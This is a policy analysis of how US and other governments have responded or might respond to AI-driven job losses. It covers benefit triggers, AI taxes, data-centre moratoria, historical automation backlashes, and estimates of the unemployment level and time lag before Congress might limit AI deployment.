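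Wyden's plan builds on an earlier bill that had a much more sensitive trigger. The *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would have made extended benefits available in every state once the national unemployment rate, averaged over three months, was at least half a percentage point above its lowest earlier average. A rise from 4.0% to 4.5% would have been enough. Neither the plan nor the bill would have required another vote in Congress, where lawmakers often take months to agree on emergency benefits.

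One part of Wyden's draft, a programme called Transition Wages, depends on AI in particular. It would support people while they retrained after losing their jobs to technological change. Accounts differ on how long the money would last, from 26 extra weeks to two years. Somebody would again have to decide whether technology caused the job loss, and states might decide differently about, for example, a claims handler dismissed after her insurer bought an AI system and merged with a rival.

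The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026) lists three co-sponsors, including Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats. Their support makes the draft more serious than most of the other proposals, especially since Democrats, after a Congress in which it had little chance, take control of both houses in January 2027.

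Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat whom many expect to run for president in 2028, introduced a bill in September 2026 that would similarly pay 75% of wages for 26 weeks. It also includes grants for careers that depend on human judgement or physical presence. An "AI Horizon Fund" would pay for these measures, starting with $30 billion from the Treasury that it would later repay. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) mentions no unemployment threshold for the benefits and no co-sponsors.

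Meanwhile, the executive branch was moving to tighten the conditions for unemployment benefits. In November 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program National Minimum Weekly Work Search Requirements* (2026) proposed requiring claimants to complete at least five job-search activities a week or meet an equivalent standard. The department can adopt this rule without a vote in Congress, so the first change displaced workers notice may be an extra condition on their benefits.

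### Taxes on AI

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants the tax on AI in his *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) to raise money for displaced workers and discourage companies from replacing workers with AI. He wrote in The American Prospect that the tax should slow job loss and fund a jobs programme like those of Franklin Roosevelt.

The tax would apply to the larger AI companies and would be the higher of two amounts, one based on tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and one based on revenue. While unemployment is low, a company would owe

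*T = max(0.02 V, 0.03 R)*

where *V* is the market value of the tokens its models process and *R* is its revenue from AI services, including some dealings with related companies. A company that sells $100 million of tokens at their market value would owe $3 million, because the revenue formula gives the higher figure. If it charges only $50 million for the same tokens, perhaps because it gives many of them away, it would owe $2 million under the token formula instead of $1.5 million. The token formula therefore makes it harder to avoid the tax by offering AI free or below cost.

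Both percentages would rise automatically with unemployment once the rate passed 5%, though the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. According to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the policy-tracking service PRIA, the rate used would be U-4, which adds discouraged workers to the unemployed and is usually a few tenths of a percentage point above the headline rate. Counting discouraged workers makes U-4 a better choice than the headline rate, though it would still miss graduates who stay at university because nobody is hiring.

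The revenue would fund a Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, unions and others to create jobs in areas such as housing, child care and local news. The jobs would have to provide at least 30 hours of work a week, and people rather than machines would have to do the main duties. Companies that run freely available models themselves would also pay if they used them to cut labour costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

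At these starting rates, the tax would barely slow displacement. Suppose an insurer pays $2 million a year for AI that replaces $10 million of wages. If the AI company passes on the whole 3% tax, the insurer pays $60,000 more and still saves $7.94 million. The tax would have to reach 400% before the AI cost as much as the workers. A small tax would matter more where AI is only slightly cheaper than a person, but such cases will become rarer if AI keeps getting cheaper. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, which uses AI, said the company would accept a tax of 10%, more than Casar proposes.

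Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, prepared another tax on AI revenue early in 2026, along with money for state and local governments to hire people who had lost their jobs. A second draft would trigger what Schatz's office called an "automatic, whole of government response" if national unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters in a row, according to Kumaresan's *AI Tax Coming?* (2026).

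Four proposals therefore have a trigger based on unemployment:

| Proposal | Statistic | Level | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession readiness bill | National unemployment, three-month average | 0.5 points above an earlier low | Extended benefits in every state | Proposed in 2025 |
| Casar | U-4 unemployment | Above 5% | Higher tax on AI | Sent to two House committees in August 2026 |
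| Schatz | National unemployment | Above 5.5% for two quarters | Automatic federal response | Draft reported in March 2026 |
| Wyden | Unemployment | 8.5% | Benefits for up to 52 weeks | Draft of October 2026 |

All four triggers would respond to unemployment from any cause, so no one would have to prove that AI was responsible, but a banking crisis could also raise the tax on AI. None of the triggers would lead to a ban or a cap on AI. Casar's comes closest, because a high enough tax rate would reduce the use of AI just when many people were out of work.

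Kelly's fund would depend on new taxes on digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a more radical version in June 2026. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, that would give the government half of each company. The fund would pay dividends to the public and spend money on health care, education and housing. The bill had no co-sponsors when Kelly introduced his.

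Sanders's plan would give the government votes in the companies, which it could use to slow them down. But a government that pays dividends and benefits out of AI profits also has a reason to want those profits to grow. Kelly's fund would create the same incentive, as would, to a lesser extent, any tax on AI that pays for popular programmes.

### Why Congress avoids limits on AI at work

Leicht expected both parties to avoid what *AI & Jobs* calls adoption barriers, rules that keep AI out of certain work. Republicans want to keep their new allies in the technology industry, while Democrats fear that voters will see them as hostile to technology. Unions might welcome such barriers, but Leicht thinks they have little influence in either party and that their members' jobs are less exposed to AI. Leicht argues that companies would find ways around the rules, and that countries with strict limits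 would lose out to others.

The federal bills fit this prediction well, since nearly all of them would leave companies free to replace any worker. Leicht was less accurate about compensation and taxes. The essay describes the existing proposals as too radical or impractical for mainstream politicians, but the leader of the Senate Democrats has since backed longer benefits, and several Democrats want to tax AI. Leicht's point about unions also seems too strong, given what drivers' unions have achieved in state legislatures.

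Congress could remove limits that states adopt. *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, an article by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, describes a 269-page bipartisan draft from two House members. The draft contains rules on layoffs and labour market monitoring, but it would also override state AI laws. If the override covered rules about work, the draft could reduce the number of limits on AI deployment, even though it was partly a response to job fears.

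### Data centres

In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres, the clearest attempt to limit AI development partly to protect jobs. The bill would stop construction across the country until Congress adopted national safeguards, including some for workers. The moratorium would begin when the bill became law, and a later Congress would decide when to lift it. Neither the start nor the end would be tied to an unemployment figure.

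A national moratorium could significantly slow AI development, because training and running larger models requires more computing power. Companies could still use their existing data centres, find more efficient methods or build abroad, so the effect would grow over time. But the bill has not come close to passing. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at J.P. Morgan, wrote after the midterm elections that earlier efforts to slow construction had either been temporary or "struggled to advance", as Cameron reports.

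Local opposition had more success. J.P. Morgan Asset Management counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026, and 40 of them went against development. Some candidates who had supported data centres also faced opposition from voters.

Jobs were probably a minor motive in these local contests. Cameron describes electricity and water use as prominent complaints, and the whole issue as a stand-in for the cost of living, while fear of job losses feeds a more general opposition to AI. This makes sense, because a local ban does little to protect local jobs. If a county in Ohio refuses a data centre, the company can build it in Indiana, and an Ohio insurer can use it just as easily to replace claims handlers. The county avoids the noise, the loss of farmland and the demand on its water supply. But it also gives up construction work, which is why building unions often support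 data centres and why someone who cares mainly about jobs could reasonably vote either way.

Fear of AI may still have strengthened local opposition to data centres. A resident who opposes a data centre because of its effect on electricity bills has less reason to compromise if she also expects AI to make her daughter's degree worthless. But it would be a mistake to count all 40 local defeats for data centres as victories for workers who fear losing their jobs to AI.

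The ballots slow data centre construction more than they stop it. Aliaga expects longer negotiations, higher costs and further delays. Many of the more than 3,000 counties in the United States still welcome the tax revenue. If opposition spreads to most places with enough land and electricity, companies will find it harder to move projects elsewhere, and local votes could then limit construction nationwide without a law from Congress.

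Higher taxes could slow data-centre construction too. Along with the benefits bill, Wyden published a draft tax on data-centre operators that would direct some of the revenue to displaced workers. The draft would also remove several tax breaks, including the faster deductions for new equipment that Trump's 2017 tax law expanded. These changes would make data centres more expensive nationwide, so a company could not avoid the added cost by moving to another state.

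### The SAFE AI Act draft

Concern about safety prompted the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), the bill would let the government block dangerous models and require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start. In early December 2026, the bill was still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter.

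Even very high unemployment would not trigger the limits or oblige the regulator to act. Fear of job losses could still help such a law pass. A member of Congress whose voters are worried about work may support a bill that slows AI for safety reasons, particularly if a bill that slows it to protect jobs has no chance of passing. The resulting limit would slow AI just as much, but it would be hard to tell how much of it was due to job fears.

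### Dismissals in China

Chinese courts and arbitrators have protected some workers without any new law. In a case that the Beijing authorities publicised in December 2025, a worker who had collected map data won against a company that automated the task and then dismissed the worker. In a Hangzhou case that became widely known in spring 2026, a supervisor won against a technology company. After AI took over the supervisor's work, the company had offered another post at 40% less pay and dismissed the supervisor for refusing it.

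The cases depended on a clause in China's Labour Contract Law that lets employers dismiss people with notice if a major change in objective circumstances makes the contract impossible to carry out. Under the Beijing and Hangzhou decisions, adopting AI is the company's own business choice and does not count as such a change. An employer who dismisses someone unlawfully usually owes double severance (two months' pay for each year of service) and may have to take the person back.

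The rulings only weakly limit the deployment of AI. Companies can use any amount of AI if they keep or retrain their staff, and a company that saves a dismissed worker's whole salary recovers the extra severance in ten months. The rulings don't protect job applicants, and they give employers another reason to shrink their workforce by not hiring. But they do protect office workers without a union or a licence, whom almost no American measure protects from replacement by AI.

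### What has become law

By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any measure in response to AI job losses. Bills still pending when its term ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The states have done slightly more. New York added its question on layoff notices in direct response to concern about AI and work, but the question only collects information. Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned the use of AI to provide therapy, though therapists can still use it for tasks such as scheduling. State officials presented the ban mainly as protection for patients, but they also said it would protect the jobs of mental health workers, though AI had displaced hardly any of them.

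The only clear cases are one question on a form and a ban in one profession, and neither slows the development of AI. Other states may have passed similar laws for particular professions.

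## How much job loss would it take?

The political scientist Andrew Hall, who co-wrote the study of congressional votes on trade with China, has made the most explicit estimate. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, published in May 2026, he predicts that a populist backlash against AI will begin once unemployment has risen by at least two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI. He admits the number is arbitrary and speculative. It is a reasonable guess for when Congress would pay for more help, but past cases suggest that a limit on AI could come well before that point or still not have come long after it.

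### Where the two points come from

Hall uses "backlash" to mean concrete demands for punitive policies rather than a general dislike of AI. Hall expects people to demand bans on AI in particular sectors, a rule that workers must consent to automation, much higher taxes, and action against the largest AI companies.

Recent research on elections suggests that a one-point rise in unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point. By that estimate, a two-point rise before the 2028 election would lower the Republicans' share by about two points, and a loss that size would have defeated Donald Trump in 2024. If unemployment rose by five or six points, as it did after the financial crisis, Hall would expect a crushing Republican defeat.

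By this reasoning, the rise in unemployment needed to change an election depends on how close the election is, so two points is not a fixed threshold. Trump won Pennsylvania, the decisive state, by 1.7 points, so he would have lost if one voter in a hundred had switched to his opponent. By Hall's rule, a one-point rise in unemployment would have been enough. In a less evenly divided country, a four-point rise might not change the result.

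Saunders, in *AIPolitics 15*, accepts the threshold but doubts anyone could show that AI caused the rise. AI companies hold the most detailed data on which tasks their models take over. Saunders credits Anthropic with publishing some of it, and cites press reports that OpenAI dropped several internal studies, including one on long-run economic forecasts. A law that took effect automatically after a certain number of AI job losses would depend heavily on good data. Such data probably matters less for public opinion, since many people already blame AI for losses that have not happened.

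### Does unemployment cost the governing party votes?

Unemployment is linked to how people vote, but not reliably. In October 2020 American unemployment was 6.9%, more than three points higher than a year earlier, yet Trump won a slightly larger share of the popular vote than in 2016. By October 2024 the rate had fallen to 4.1%, but the share won by the Democrats, who held the presidency, fell by three points. The pandemic and the inflation that followed made both elections unusual, but so would AI displacing millions of people.

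Hall's rule also rests mostly on periods when jobs and output fell together, as Hall points out, but AI could displace workers during a boom. In *Processing macroeconomic signals*, Christensen, Persson and Schwenk (2025) gave people in Germany, Sweden and the United States separate pieces of news about growth, unemployment, inflation and the stock market. Each affected how people intended to vote, and inflation had the strongest influence on their view of the economy. If AI raised growth and held down prices, a government might therefore win back some of the votes it lost over jobs. Hall expects the reverse, because people may be angrier about losing out in a boom than in a slump. The experiments can't settle this, because reading that the economy has grown is very different from watching other people get rich.

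Unemployment may help Democrats more than it hurts the party in power. Wright (2012), in *Unemployment and the Democratic Electoral Advantage*, compared county results in 175 midterm elections for governor and four presidential elections between 1994 and 2010. Higher unemployment raised the Democratic vote even when Democrats were in office, though less than when Republicans were. Wright attributes this to voters trusting Democrats more to deal with unemployment. Park and Reeves (2020), in *Local Unemployment and Voting for President*, found that in the elections of 2008, 2012 and 2016 local unemployment increased support for Democrats but also made people gloomier about the national economy, which hurt the president's party. In 2028 both effects would favour the Democrats. If they won and unemployment kept rising, the first effect would still help them but the second would hurt them.

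The best recent evidence on layoffs points to a smaller effect than Hall's. American employers with at least 100 workers must usually give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. *From Pink Slips to Polling Stations* (Hernandez Martinez, Krolikowski and McCallum, 2026) uses a collection of about 85,000 of these notices to compare counties that had a large announced layoff with similar counties in the same state that did not. The median case affected 206 workers, or 1.1% of the county's labour force.

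After a large announcement, the gap between the Democratic and Republican votes shifted 0.5 points towards the Democrats, measured as a share of all adult citizens. A one-point rise in county unemployment was associated with a shift of about the same size. Since about half of adult citizens voted in the average election studied, a 0.5-point shift is roughly one point of the votes cast. Hall's rule implies a shift of two points, because a party that loses one point to its opponent falls two points further behind. But comparisons between places miss nationwide shifts, so the national effect could be larger.

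Layoffs outside manufacturing had similar effects, so announcements of office layoffs would probably matter too. Turnout among Republican leaners fell by 4.2 points relative to turnout among Democratic leaners, while few people seem to have switched parties. Hernandez Martinez and colleagues found no detectable change in which party won and no clear penalty for incumbents.

### From lost votes to limits on AI

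Hall's rule covers only the loss of votes. That loss would produce a limit on AI only if the winners wanted one, and people who vote against a president over unemployment may just want work or money. In the counties with mass layoffs, government payments to residents rose, but mainly through programmes such as unemployment insurance and food assistance that grow automatically when people lose work. Hernandez Martinez and colleagues found no sign that the change in votes had led to more generous policy. This is weak evidence about the effect of a national shift, because one county can hardly change federal law.

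The automation scare is a better test because it met both of Hall's conditions. Average unemployment rose from about 3% in 1953 to 6.8% in 1958, nearly twice the proposed threshold, and many people blamed machines. The president's party lost almost 50 House seats that November and the presidency two years later. The new government paid for retraining but did not restrict automation. Pethokoukis (2026), in *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out*, likens the present mix of low unemployment and growing fear to that period. The comparison best fits the mid-1960s, when unemployment had already fallen, and the earlier years are better evidence of what happens when it rises.

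AI could still turn out differently. *AI is primarily a blue state problem* (Bove, 2026) reports a survey in which 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. A party that took office after a rise in unemployment would therefore find more support for restrictions than Kennedy did. Voters would not necessarily trust that party on AI, though. In another poll that Bove cites, only 20% thought Republicans would govern AI better, and 19% chose Democrats.

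Politicians may also turn against AI without any rise in unemployment. *The year tech started losing* (Weigel, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres has made sceptics of both Democrats and Republicans, while unemployment was close to 4%. *The Coming AI Backlash* (McGuire) predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 election because of its effects on civil liberties and national security as well as jobs. If so, job losses might only have to add to existing opposition, and fewer would be enough to trigger political limits.

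### How many people two points means

The American labour force is about 170 million people, so a two-point rise in the unemployment rate means 3.4 million more unemployed. That is about twice the 1.5 to 2 million jobs lost to Chinese imports between 2000 and 2007, and about 16 times the layoffs that companies have attributed to AI since 2023.

These comparisons understate how much displacement the threshold requires. The unemployment rate counts people who are out of work at one moment, while the other figures add up losses over several years, during which many of the people affected found new jobs. If *d* workers lose their jobs each month and stay unemployed for an average of *m* months, the number of extra unemployed people settles at

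*N = d × m*

If displaced workers need six months to find another job, AI has to displace about 570,000 people a month to keep 3.4 million unemployed. Companies have blamed AI for about 5,000 layoffs a month.

By the same formula, job losses from Chinese imports never came close to Hall's threshold. Two million jobs over seven years is about 24,000 a month. Even if every displaced worker had looked for a job for a full year, the losses would have added only about 0.2 percentage points to the unemployment rate. The rate averaged 4.0% in 2000 and 4.6% in 2007, and it was below 4% for most of 2018, when the broad tariffs began. So job losses too small to show up clearly in national unemployment helped produce a major national restriction, though on imports rather than on a technology.

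The formula also means that AI could raise the unemployment rate by two percentage points without causing any extra layoffs. About 6.8 million Americans are unemployed now. If employers used AI to avoid hiring, and the average job search became 50% longer, about 10.2 million people would be unemployed, or 6%. Few of them would know that AI was the reason, so the first of Hall's conditions could be met without the second.

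The same number of lost jobs can also raise unemployment much less. Suppose AI leaves the country with 3.4 million fewer jobs than it would otherwise have had. The result depends on what the people who would have held them do next:

| What happens to the 3.4 million people | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|
| All look for work | 6.0% |
| Half look for work and half leave the labour force | 5.1% |
| A quarter look for work, a quarter leave the labour force, and half are young people who stay in education | 4.5% |
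| All are young people who stay in education | 4.0% |

The last row is an extreme case that would take years to develop. Roughly four million Americans reach their early twenties each year. Even if AI kept a quarter of them out of work, the total would take more than three years to reach 3.4 million.

Displaced workers may also find jobs that pay less. Saunders discusses an argument by the economist Alex Imas that as AI makes many goods and services cheaper, people will spend more on work that they value partly for the human contact, such as care and teaching. If most displaced workers take these jobs, unemployment may never rise by two points, which is Hall's trigger, but people could still be angry. Politics changed in the American towns hit by Chinese imports even though those towns eventually gained enough new jobs to replace the ones they had lost.

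### Losses and results compared

The table compares the main cases by the size of the loss, whom or what people blamed, who organised the response, and the result.

| Case | Size and concentration of the loss | What people blamed | Organisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, 1811–1817 | A few textile trades in the Midlands and the north | Machines, low pay and hiring practices | Secret groups without the vote | Death penalty for frame breaking |
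| Swing riots, 1830 | Up to half of a labourer's winter income in grain districts | Threshing machines, among other things | Local crowds without the vote | No legal limit, but probably a delay in some districts |
| United States, 1930s | Unemployment of about 25%, nationwide | The slump, and partly machines | Trade associations and unions | Limits on machine hours for about two years, mainly to support prices |
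| German cigar making, 1933 | About 130,000 jobs at risk in a few districts | Machines | No free unions, many small firms | Limit on cigar machines for about 20 years |
| Automation scare, 1958–1966 | Unemployment of up to 6.8%, worst in mining and factory areas | Machines | Strong unions | Retraining |
| Chinese imports, from 2000 | 1% to 1.5% of American jobs, concentrated in factory towns | China and trade deals | Industries and members of Congress | Narrow limits, then broad tariffs |
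| Industrial robots in the US, to 2015 | About 0.5% of workers, concentrated in factory areas | Mostly trade and immigration | Weak unions | Votes for Trump, no limit |
| Financial crisis, 2007–2010 | Unemployment up by more than five points, nationwide | Banks | Both parties under public pressure | Longer benefits, stimulus and limits on banks |
| Pandemic, 2020 | Unemployment up by 11 points in two months | The virus and lockdowns | Little needed | Very generous benefits |
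| East and Gulf Coast ports, 2024–2025 | Few jobs lost yet, fewer than 50,000 workers on strike | Machines | A union that could close the ports | Limits in a contract |
| Generative AI, 2022–2026 | Fewer openings for young office workers | AI | Little outside a few occupations | No federal law |

Larger job losses did not make limits on machines more likely. Dockworkers won limits before machines had displaced many of them. Far more Americans were out of work when unemployment reached 10.0% in October 2009 and 14.8% in April 2020, but no limits on technology followed. Hardly anyone thought machines had caused the unemployment. In 2020 Congress gave unemployed people an extra $600 a week, and companies used more technology than before because it let people work from home.

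The financial crisis supports Hall's second condition. People blamed banks, and in July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which restricted banks' trading and tightened supervision of them. So Congress can restrict a powerful industry after a large rise in unemployment if the public holds that industry responsible. But the banks had also needed public money to survive, so they were less able to resist new limits than an AI company with record profits would be.

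An ordinary recession could meet Hall's first condition even if AI caused none of the job losses, because most American recessions since the 1940s have raised unemployment by two points or more. Many people are already worried about AI, so they might blame it for job losses in a slump that began in the property market, and those losses could then lead to limits on AI.

The table makes limits look easier to win than they are, because it includes the dockworkers and cigar makers but leaves out many occupations that lost work without winning limits. American typists and telephone operators, for example, lost hundreds of thousands of jobs to machines in the twentieth century and won no comparable limit. Being small and highly exposed is therefore not enough for an occupation to win limits.

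### Voters judge by people like themselves

A national unemployment rate can hide severe job losses in one group. In *Mecro-Economic Voting* (2014), the political scientists Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg propose that people judge the national economy by what happens to others like themselves. When they asked people to estimate the unemployment rate, the answers varied with the economic conditions of similar people and correlated with how respondents voted. This may explain an older observation by the economist George Stigler, cited by Hall, that recessions change far more votes than the people who lose their jobs could account for.

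Suppose 40% of workers are graduates, and AI puts 5% of them out of work while nobody else is affected. The national unemployment rate rises by two points. A graduate whose friends and relatives are all graduates sees a rise of five points, about as large as in the financial crisis, while a plumber whose friends all work in construction sees none. The graduate may want drastic measures while the plumber still thinks the economy is doing well. On this theory, some voters could want action before the country reaches Hall's threshold, and others might still see no need for it afterward.

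Where graduates live would also affect the result. Brookings' *The political geography of AI exposure* found that 62 of the 100 counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024. These 62 counties have 75% of the 100 counties' population, according to Fortune (2026). Many are safe Democratic areas such as Manhattan, where extra Democratic votes would rarely change who wins a general election. Anger over job losses there might matter more in primaries, by deciding which Democrats reach Congress. A Republican from a rural district would feel much less pressure.

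Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, expects these workers to be forceful activists. He told Fortune (2026) that many live in swing-state suburbs, and that they write, analyse data and know their congressman's phone number. They are better placed to make themselves heard than the farm labourers of the Swing riots were, but few have a union to organise them.

So far AI may have helped the places where it is most in demand. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, studied how voting in American counties changed between the 2020 and 2024 elections as employers advertised more jobs that required AI skills. A one-standard-deviation increase in this demand raised the Democratic vote by 3.4 percentage points. They attribute this partly to moderates who rewarded the party in power for a stronger local economy, and partly to an inflow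 of graduates. One standard deviation was only about 0.1 percentage points of vacancies, so the effect looks too large to come from AI jobs alone. Still, exposed cities also gain work from AI, which could delay a backlash there.

Simpler office jobs may go before graduates' jobs. Hall notes that complex jobs combine many tasks, and a company can replace the worker only if AI handles nearly all of them. Brookings (2026) counts 37.1 million highly exposed American workers and estimates that 6.1 million of them would struggle to find other work because they have little savings, few transferable skills or few local opportunities. Most do clerical or administrative work, and 86% are women. If all 6.1 million lost their jobs and kept looking for new ones, unemployment would rise by about 3.6 percentage points, but they would have less money and influence than Chakravorti's suburban professionals.

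### What forecasters expect

Most economists do not expect unemployment to rise by two points. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that Hall reports, economists expected unemployment of around 5% overall, and 6% in both 2030 and 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. Unemployment is 4.0% today, so the rapid scenario would just reach Hall's two-point threshold. Saunders gives a figure of about 5% for the rapid scenario, which would fall short of the threshold.

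In the rapid scenario, the economists expected more people to stop looking for work. Their forecasts for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 ranged from roughly 45% to 65%, compared with about 62% now. One percentage point is about 2.7 million people, so a three-point fall would take about eight million people out of the labour force without adding to the number of unemployed. An ageing population would cause part of any fall, making it even harder to tell how much AI had contributed.

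Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned of 10% to 20% unemployment within five years and the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs. That would mean 10 to 27 million more unemployed people. Even the lower figure is three times Hall's threshold and above the 8.5% at which Senator Wyden's draft would extend benefits to a year.

*Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2025) reaches a similar range with an economic model in which AI learns from workers and then replaces some of them. Its main estimate is that AI eventually eliminates 23% of employment, with about half of that loss occurring within five years. If everyone affected kept looking for work, unemployment would be about 15% after five years. But the results depend heavily on the model's assumptions, and under some of them employment rises.

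The economists in the survey disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how capable AI would become. Faster technical progress than they expected would therefore not be enough to prove Amodei right. But it would make the high forecasts harder to dismiss, because the past is a poor guide to an economy in which AI can do most office work.

### Rough thresholds for three responses

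The following ranges are judgements based on the cases, and the last is the least certain. They are for the United States, with unemployment starting at about 4%.

| Response | Rise in national unemployment | Extra unemployed people | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deployment limit in one occupation or sector | None needed | None needed | A visible threat, and workers who can stop production or block a permit |
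| New national compensation | 1 to 2 points | 1.7 to 3.4 million | Few, since the cause hardly matters |
| A national deployment limit | 3 to 6 points for more than a year | 5 to 10 million | The public blames AI, and the governing party wants a limit |

The range for compensation is the best supported. Congress extended unemployment benefits in March 2002 and June 2008, when the unemployment rate had risen by about 1.8 and 1.2 points from its previous low. Both parties are used to extending benefits, and they can do so without agreeing on why people are out of work.

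The estimate of how far unemployment would have to rise before the country limited AI deployment is based on two cases. In the 1950s, unemployment rose by nearly four percentage points without leading to limits on machines, although many people blamed them. The rise of more than five points after 2007 led Congress to restrict the banks. AI is already unpopular, which is a reason to start the range at three points. The limit would probably apply first to particular uses, such as dismissing staff whom AI has replaced, because banning AI from all office work would hurt too many employers.

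These numbers could be lower if the job losses were concentrated in a few towns or one large profession, where the damage would be easier to see, as it was with Chinese imports. They could also be lower because a president might be able to act under existing laws, as Trump did with tariffs. If many displaced people stopped looking for work, the fall in employment would be a better measure than the unemployment rate. A loss of 5 to 10 million jobs could then produce the same pressure while unemployment stayed below 7%.

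There is no comparable range for a limit on AI development, because none of these governments stopped anyone from inventing better machines. Calls for a "science holiday" in the 1930s failed even with unemployment at 25%. Job losses would more likely win votes for a bill prompted by safety fears, such as the SAFE AI Act.

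## Would politics react in time?

A national limit on AI would probably come three or four years after the first large job losses, though a president who relied on existing powers could act in under a year. If the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast is right, either would come too late to affect the most important advances. If progress is as slow as the AI researcher Ege Erdil expects, there is plenty of time for a limit, but the job losses may be too gradual to produce one.

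### The parts of the lag

The delay between the arrival of a capable machine and a political limit on it has several parts, some of which can overlap. Earlier cases give a rough idea of how long each part takes.

| Part of the lag | Duration in past cases | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Employers adopt the machine | 24 years before threshing machines sold widely; about 19 years for major discoveries, by the automation commission's estimate | Yes, by many years |
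| Losses appear in statistics | Weeks for unemployment; over ten years for a convincing estimate of jobs lost to Chinese imports | Partly |
| People blame the cause | Mostly never for robots | Yes, many already blame AI |
| An election or crisis makes politicians act | Up to two years for Congress and four for the presidency | Only by causing a crisis |
| A measure passes | Five weeks for the Frame Breaking Act of 1812; ten months for the retraining law of 1962; 22 months from the collapse of Lehman Brothers to the bank law of 2010 | Hardly |
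| The measure takes effect | About a month for the first industry code of 1933; 18 months for most of the SAFE AI Act draft | Hardly |

AI could shorten adoption the most. An insurer needs only a subscription to start using AI, whereas a farmer had to buy a threshing machine and find horses to drive it. Within three years of ChatGPT's release, the most exposed occupations had noticeably fewer young workers. A recession could speed up job losses. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research in which up to 90% of job losses from automation happened in the first year of recessions. Firms might therefore use AI for years without laying off many people and then cut staff all at once.

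People may blame AI for job losses immediately, since many already fear it and newspapers report layoffs on the day a company announces them. Leicht adds in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* that AI affects many kinds of work at once. The rest of a country can ignore losses confined to one region or industry, but most people may come to know someone who lost a job to AI.

AI can draft a bill in minutes, but it cannot bring an election forward. Members of Congress still have to bargain over what the bill should do, and agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before they can enforce it. Companies can then sue, and courts can strike the rule down, as the Supreme Court did with the industry codes of the 1930s after two years.

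Politicians could also stop helping AI companies, which would be quicker. Leicht lists fast permits, energy projects and public-private partnerships as support that parties could withdraw, perhaps even before job losses were large. They could do much of this without a new law. Withdrawing support would slow the construction of data centres but do little about AI systems that companies already run.

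### Governments can act within weeks

In March 2020 Congress passed three relief laws in three weeks. The largest, worth about $2 trillion, became law on 27 March, two weeks after President Trump declared a national emergency. The Senate approved it unanimously on the night of 25 March, before the government published the best measure of the job losses. The next morning it reported that 3.3 million people had claimed unemployment benefits in a week, up from 282,000 the week before.

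Congress could move this quickly because hardly anyone opposed the law. The government borrowed the money, so no industry had to pay, and nobody could blame the unemployed for a virus. Congress also built on existing benefits. It chose a flat $600 a week partly because many states' old computer systems could not have calculated a percentage of each person's wage. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that governments design and pilot wage insurance now, which would give them an existing program to expand if AI displaced many workers.

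States also restricted businesses quickly. On 19 March 2020, California ordered its residents to stay at home, and most other states followed within weeks. Governors issued these orders under existing emergency powers, and the orders closed far more businesses than any likely limit on AI would. But people accepted them because they feared dying of Covid-19 and expected the closures to be short.

Tariffs show that a president can restrict an economic activity quickly without a health emergency. On 1 February 2025, Trump ordered a 10% tariff on Chinese goods, which took effect three days later. By mid-April, the new tariffs on most Chinese goods had reached 145%. Trump's first tariffs on China, in 2018, had followed an investigation of almost a year. In 2025 he moved faster by using a 1977 law on international emergencies, but the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the law did not authorise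 tariffs.

A president has strong powers over exports of AI chips. In October 2022 the government restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and the main rules were in force within two weeks. But no existing law clearly lets a president cap the training of AI models at home or stop an insurer from replacing its staff with AI. A president could issue such an order within weeks, but a court might suspend it before it had much effect.

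Congress could also shorten the lag by passing a limit in advance that takes effect if unemployment reaches a certain rate. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* recommends preparing such self-activating measures, though Hall thinks American economic policy nearly always follows a disruption instead of anticipating it. No current bill contains such a limit.

### From job losses in 2027 to a limit in force

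Suppose large job losses begin in the United States in April 2027. The unemployment rate starts at 4.0% and rises by a quarter of a percentage point, or about 425,000 people, each month, and the public blames AI from the start. A rise of three points, the low end of the range suggested earlier, is enough to produce a national limit. The party that wins the next election has promised such a limit.

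| Date | Event | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | Large losses begin | Unemployment is 4.0% |
| April 2028 | Unemployment reaches 7.0% | It then stays at least that high |
| November 2028 | Voters elect a president and Congress | The winners want a limit |
| January 2029 | The new government takes office | It starts work on a law at once |
| December 2029 | The law passes | Congress needs about as long as it did for the retraining law of 1962 |
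| December 2030 | The limit takes effect | Regulators need a year, and the courts let the law stand |

The lag in this example is three years and eight months. About nine months of that pass between unemployment becoming high enough and a willing government taking office.

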